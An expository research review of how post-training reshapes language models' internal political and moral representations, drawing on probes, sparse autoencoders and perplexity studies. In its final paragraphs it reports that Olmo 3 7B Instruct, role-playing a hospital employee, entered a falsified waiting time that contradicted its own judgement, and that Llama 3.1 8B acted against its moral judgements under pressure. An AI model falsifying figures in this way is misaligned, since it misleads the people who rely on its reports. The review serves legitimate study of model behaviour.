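Scale is the least certain of the three explanations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how far SFT and DPO each narrowed the choice of continuations when OLMo 2 models wrote stories. SFT reduced it more in the 7B model (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), but DPO reduced it more in the 13B model (25.6%, against 14.9% for SFT). Preference training might therefore matter more in larger models, which would fit Nguyen's result at 32B. But two sizes can't establish a trend, particularly if the training recipes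 also differed. The Gemini models, which are probably much larger, also showed little change after SFT on the safety tests. Bhatia and colleagues tested nothing above 8B, so their conclusion about stances might not hold for larger models.

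## Does a large change in answers mean a large change inside the model?

Post-training can reverse a model's answers on a topic. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, DPO on deliberately one-sided data raised opposition to abortion by 0.90. Such training may rewrite what the model represents about abortion, or it may change only how the model uses that representation. The answers look the same either way, but when a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

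### What a linear probe measures

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A linear probe assigns a weight to each number and adds up the results:

s = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆

Researchers train a probe by recording the hidden state for each of a set of texts of two known kinds, then finding weights that give one kind high scores and the other low ones. The weights define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the score measures how far a hidden state lies along it.

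Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found that models represent political perspectives linearly, with similar perspectives close together. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for such a direction in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Probes on the earliest layers did little better than chance. At layer 18, a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. The average score was 0.080 for Republicans and −0.086 for Democrats, a gap of nearly two standard deviations.

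If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off midway between the parties would classify about 83% of the tweets correctly. When Tam asked the model directly for each author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The hidden states therefore seem to contain more information about party than the model's answers do. But part of the gap may arise because the probe was trained on labelled tweets, while the model answered without examples.

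### Narrower scores and balanced answers

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) then compared this model with its base model on 84 prompts. These included contested issues, historical events, science and everyday matters, and many were unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be...". Tam recorded both models' hidden states at layer 18 and scored them with the same probe.

| Score on the partisan direction | Base model | Post-trained model |
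|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |

The base model often took a side. It called Medicare for All a disaster and abortion access a right. The post-trained model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion question. The two models gave similar advice on how to cook a steak.

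Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the text the model writes. In another test, altering the hidden states changed the base model's political text, but the post-trained model's text stayed balanced.

The narrowing would remain without the base model's highest-scoring prompt, which was about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That prompt accounts for nearly 30% of the variance in the base model's scores, but without it their standard deviation would still be about 0.20. But a chat template could explain some of the narrowing. If the post-trained model received its prompts in one, every prompt ended with the same markers, which would make the hidden states at that point more alike.

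### Has the partisan structure survived?

Tam trained the probe only on the post-trained model, and warns that the base model's scores therefore may not measure partisanship. The same direction might reflect something else in the base model, such as writing style. The highest and lowest scores fit a partisan reading, since the lowest came from a prompt about the American Civil Liberties Union. But a few well-chosen examples can't replace a probe trained on the base model.

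The narrower range also doesn't show whether post-training preserved party information. Suppose Republican texts have an average score of 0.30 and Democratic texts −0.30 in a base model, with a standard deviation of 0.30 within each party. If post-training divided every score by three, the range would shrink by two thirds, but the parties would still be two standard deviations apart and a probe would separate them equally well. The range could shrink just as much if post-training removed the difference between the parties. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to run texts with known party labels through both models.

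Even in the post-trained model, a prompt's score is hard to interpret. The average prompt scored 0.169, further towards the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, even though the answers were balanced. Tam attributes about two thirds of this offset to a constant of 0.114, which Tam says reflects where congressional tweets lie on the scale. That explanation doesn't seem to work, because the average tweet has to lie between the two parties' averages, −0.086 and 0.080. Much of the remaining offset comes from a feature that responds to formal, numbered writing rather than to party.

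Tam found that feature with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Five features that respond to partisan policy content were sometimes active in the base model but had a value of exactly zero on all 84 prompts in the post-trained model. The tool keeps only the 64 strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero, so these five may have become weaker rather than been switched off.

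*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar problem with crosscoders, another tool for comparing base and chat models. Crosscoders are trained to keep few features active, which can make a feature that both models use look unique to the chat model.

The dictionary also gives a reason to doubt that the internals stayed "intact", because on an average prompt only 18 of the 64 active features were the same in both models. The evidence that a partisan structure survived is therefore incomplete, and it comes from a single model pair.

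### Probes that work in both models

A more direct test is to train a probe on the base model and apply it to the post-trained model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* did this with true and false statements, using the same Llama 3.1 8B pair. On six sets of statements, the base model's probe classified the post-trained model's hidden states about as accurately as a probe trained on the post-trained model. Its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher.

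The base model's refusal direction had little in common with the post-trained model's. So post-training can preserve some directions and replace others, and it might have done either to the partisan direction. Tam's tweets would be suitable for the same test.

Work on moral concepts somewhat supports the idea that such structure begins in pretraining. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven model pairs and five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short scenarios to derive separate directions for each model, which avoids the problem with Tam's shared probe. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a concern scored differently from other posts.

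All five concerns were detectable in all seven base models, with Wasserstein distances of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Post-training strengthened some and weakened others:

- In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation for care rose by 0.35.
- In Mistral 7B, the separation for sanctity rose by 0.25.
- In Qwen2.5 7B, the separation fell for all five concerns, by 0.09 to 0.34.
- In Llama 3.1 70B, no concern changed by more than 0.14.

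These distances don't show what the models value. A model can detect that a post is about loyalty without favouring loyalty, just as it can recognise a Republican tweet without agreeing with it. The weaker separation in Qwen2.5 7B could therefore occur with any change in its moral answers, or with no change.

The result also depends on which internal property researchers measure. *Value Entanglement* (2026) examined how strongly models' representations of moral goodness correlate with those of correct grammar and economic value. In the layers it compared, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B did not differ significantly. In Mistral Small 24B, the two correlations changed by 1.07 and 1.31, so both reversed sign. Qwen2.5 7B thus looks altered in one study and unaltered in the other, but both may be right because they measured different properties.

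### How well models predict each party's words

Lerner and Yvon's perplexity test needs no probe, only the probabilities a model gives to politicians' texts:

perplexity = 2^(average number of bits per token)

A perplexity of 36.5 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 36.5 equally likely ones. Lerner and Yvon computed perplexity for speeches by eight groups in the European Parliament. The table compares the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) with the non-attached members, whom Lerner and Yvon place on the far right.

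| Model | EPP | Non-attached | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 36.5 | 45.1 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 153.1 | 210.5 | 1.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 25.1 | 30.8 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 29.8 | 36.9 | 1.24 |

The 0.99 correlation between base and post-trained perplexities covers only the Qwen and Llama models. Lerner and Yvon left Gemma out of their plot because its perplexities were so high, but its correlation was still 0.97.

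A correlation doesn't measure distance, because it stays the same when all the values are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. If post-training exactly quadrupled every group's perplexity, the correlation would be 1. Gemma came close to this. Its perplexity on EPP speeches, for example, rose from 36.5 to 153.1.

The relative gap between the groups also changed. The non-attached members' disadvantage in bits per token, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, grew by half in Gemma, from 0.31 to 0.46, but only from 0.30 to 0.31 in Llama. On the Portuguese speeches, Gemma's gap between the far right and the Socialists narrowed.

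A high correlation is also expected when two models process the same speeches, because speeches with rarer words or less predictable sentences are harder for any model. Calculated from Lerner and Yvon's figures, the correlation between the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, made by different companies, is 0.98. That is slightly higher than the correlation between Gemma and its own post-trained version. So the 0.99 mostly shows that the same groups' speeches are hard to predict, and it would be weak evidence for a shared political outlook even if perplexity measured one.

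Party manifestos provide another check. Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families by how well each model predicted their manifestos in ten languages, with 4 as the best possible score. In Gemma, post-training raised the conservative parties' score from 2.5 to 3.1 and lowered the social democrats' from 3.3 to 3.0, which put conservatives first. Nationalist parties stayed last at 0.5. The conclusion that post-training hardly affects these rankings therefore fits Llama better than Gemma.

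### Different measures of the same models

Perplexity may reveal little about a model's answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the perplexity ratio between non-attached members and the EPP was 1.22 before post-training and 1.24 after. But *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear shift in the same pair's answers to an American election survey. On the 2024 questions, the base model was near the political centre and the post-trained model was close to strong Democrats. The shift was smaller on the 2022 questions because the base model already leaned towards the Democrats.

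Some of the change in answers may come from models getting better at answering surveys, since the base models in that study gave an inconsistent mix of liberal and conservative answers. The two studies don't contradict each other, because perplexity doesn't measure stance.

For Llama 3.1 8B, there are also results on the internal side:

| What the study measured | Base model | Post-trained model |
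|---|---|---|
| Answers: neutral replies to politicians' posts | 0% | 11.4% |
| Prediction: perplexity ratio, non-attached to EPP | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Hidden states: standard deviation of partisan scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The first row comes from Osman and colleagues, who used multiple-choice prompts. Neutral answers were much more common in Tam's open-ended test, as one might expect when a model doesn't have to choose. The rows have no common unit, so the sizes of their changes can't be compared.

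### When a small internal change is enough

A model turns its final hidden state into answers by comparing it with a list of output weights for each token. For the answers "support" and "oppose", a change in the hidden state has this effect:

change in log-odds = Δh · (u_support − u_oppose)

Here Δh is the change in the final hidden state, and the two u's are the output weights for the two words. The dot product of two vectors depends on their directions as well as their lengths.

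Suppose the hidden state has a length of 10 and the difference between the output weights has a length of 8. A change of length 0.5 along this difference adds 4 to the log-odds. If support started at 12%, it would rise to 88%, even though the hidden state had moved by only 5% of its length. A change ten times as long, but at right angles to the difference, would not change the odds between the two answers. The length of the internal change can therefore understate or overstate the change in answers.

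In a written answer, the effect can also build on itself, since one changed token can redirect the rest of the text.

Training can also preserve a representation but reverse its effect. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models whether claims on social media were true and varied the job of the person posting them. The base model OLMo 2 32B was slightly more likely to believe a line cook than a company vice-president. Post-training reversed this bias, and the reversal appeared at the SFT stage.

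Probes could identify the type of job almost perfectly at every stage, and its direction in the hidden states stayed largely the same. In the base model, that direction pointed partly away from the direction for "false", but after SFT it no longer did. The type of job therefore affected the model's judgement differently after SFT, even though the model had not become better at detecting it.

The model's answers changed by less than one percentage point, so this is a reversal of direction rather than a large shift. The reversal also depended on the training recipe. Of two models built on the Llama 3.1 70B base, Tülu 3 developed the bias against lower-status jobs and Meta's own version didn't.

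Probes also identified the poster's star sign almost perfectly, although it had no comparable role in the model's judgements. A successful probe shows that information is present, but researchers need further evidence to show that the model uses it.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that recall can change with or without a clear change in what a probe detects inside the model. SFT reduced OLMo 2 7B's failures from 194 to 58 out of 400, and the accuracy of a probe for the correct information rose from 79% to 95%. In a version of Olmo 3 7B trained by reinforcement learning on code, recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, while the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. These were not questions about values, but the second result shows that a model's output can get worse without a detectable loss of the information it needs.

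Even a model's stated judgement may not predict what it does. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested models on situations in which breaking a rule would bring some advantage. The models judged which action was right for a person in the situation and, in a separate prompt, chose an action as that person. In one case, Olmo 3 7B Instruct judged that a hospital employee should report the true average waiting time of 38 minutes, but when it played the employee, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

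Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 8B also acted against its own moral judgements more often under pressure. The test did not detect this pattern in Tülu 3, which was built on the same base model, so pretraining alone can't explain the difference. Comparing only the two models' moral judgements would not have revealed this difference.
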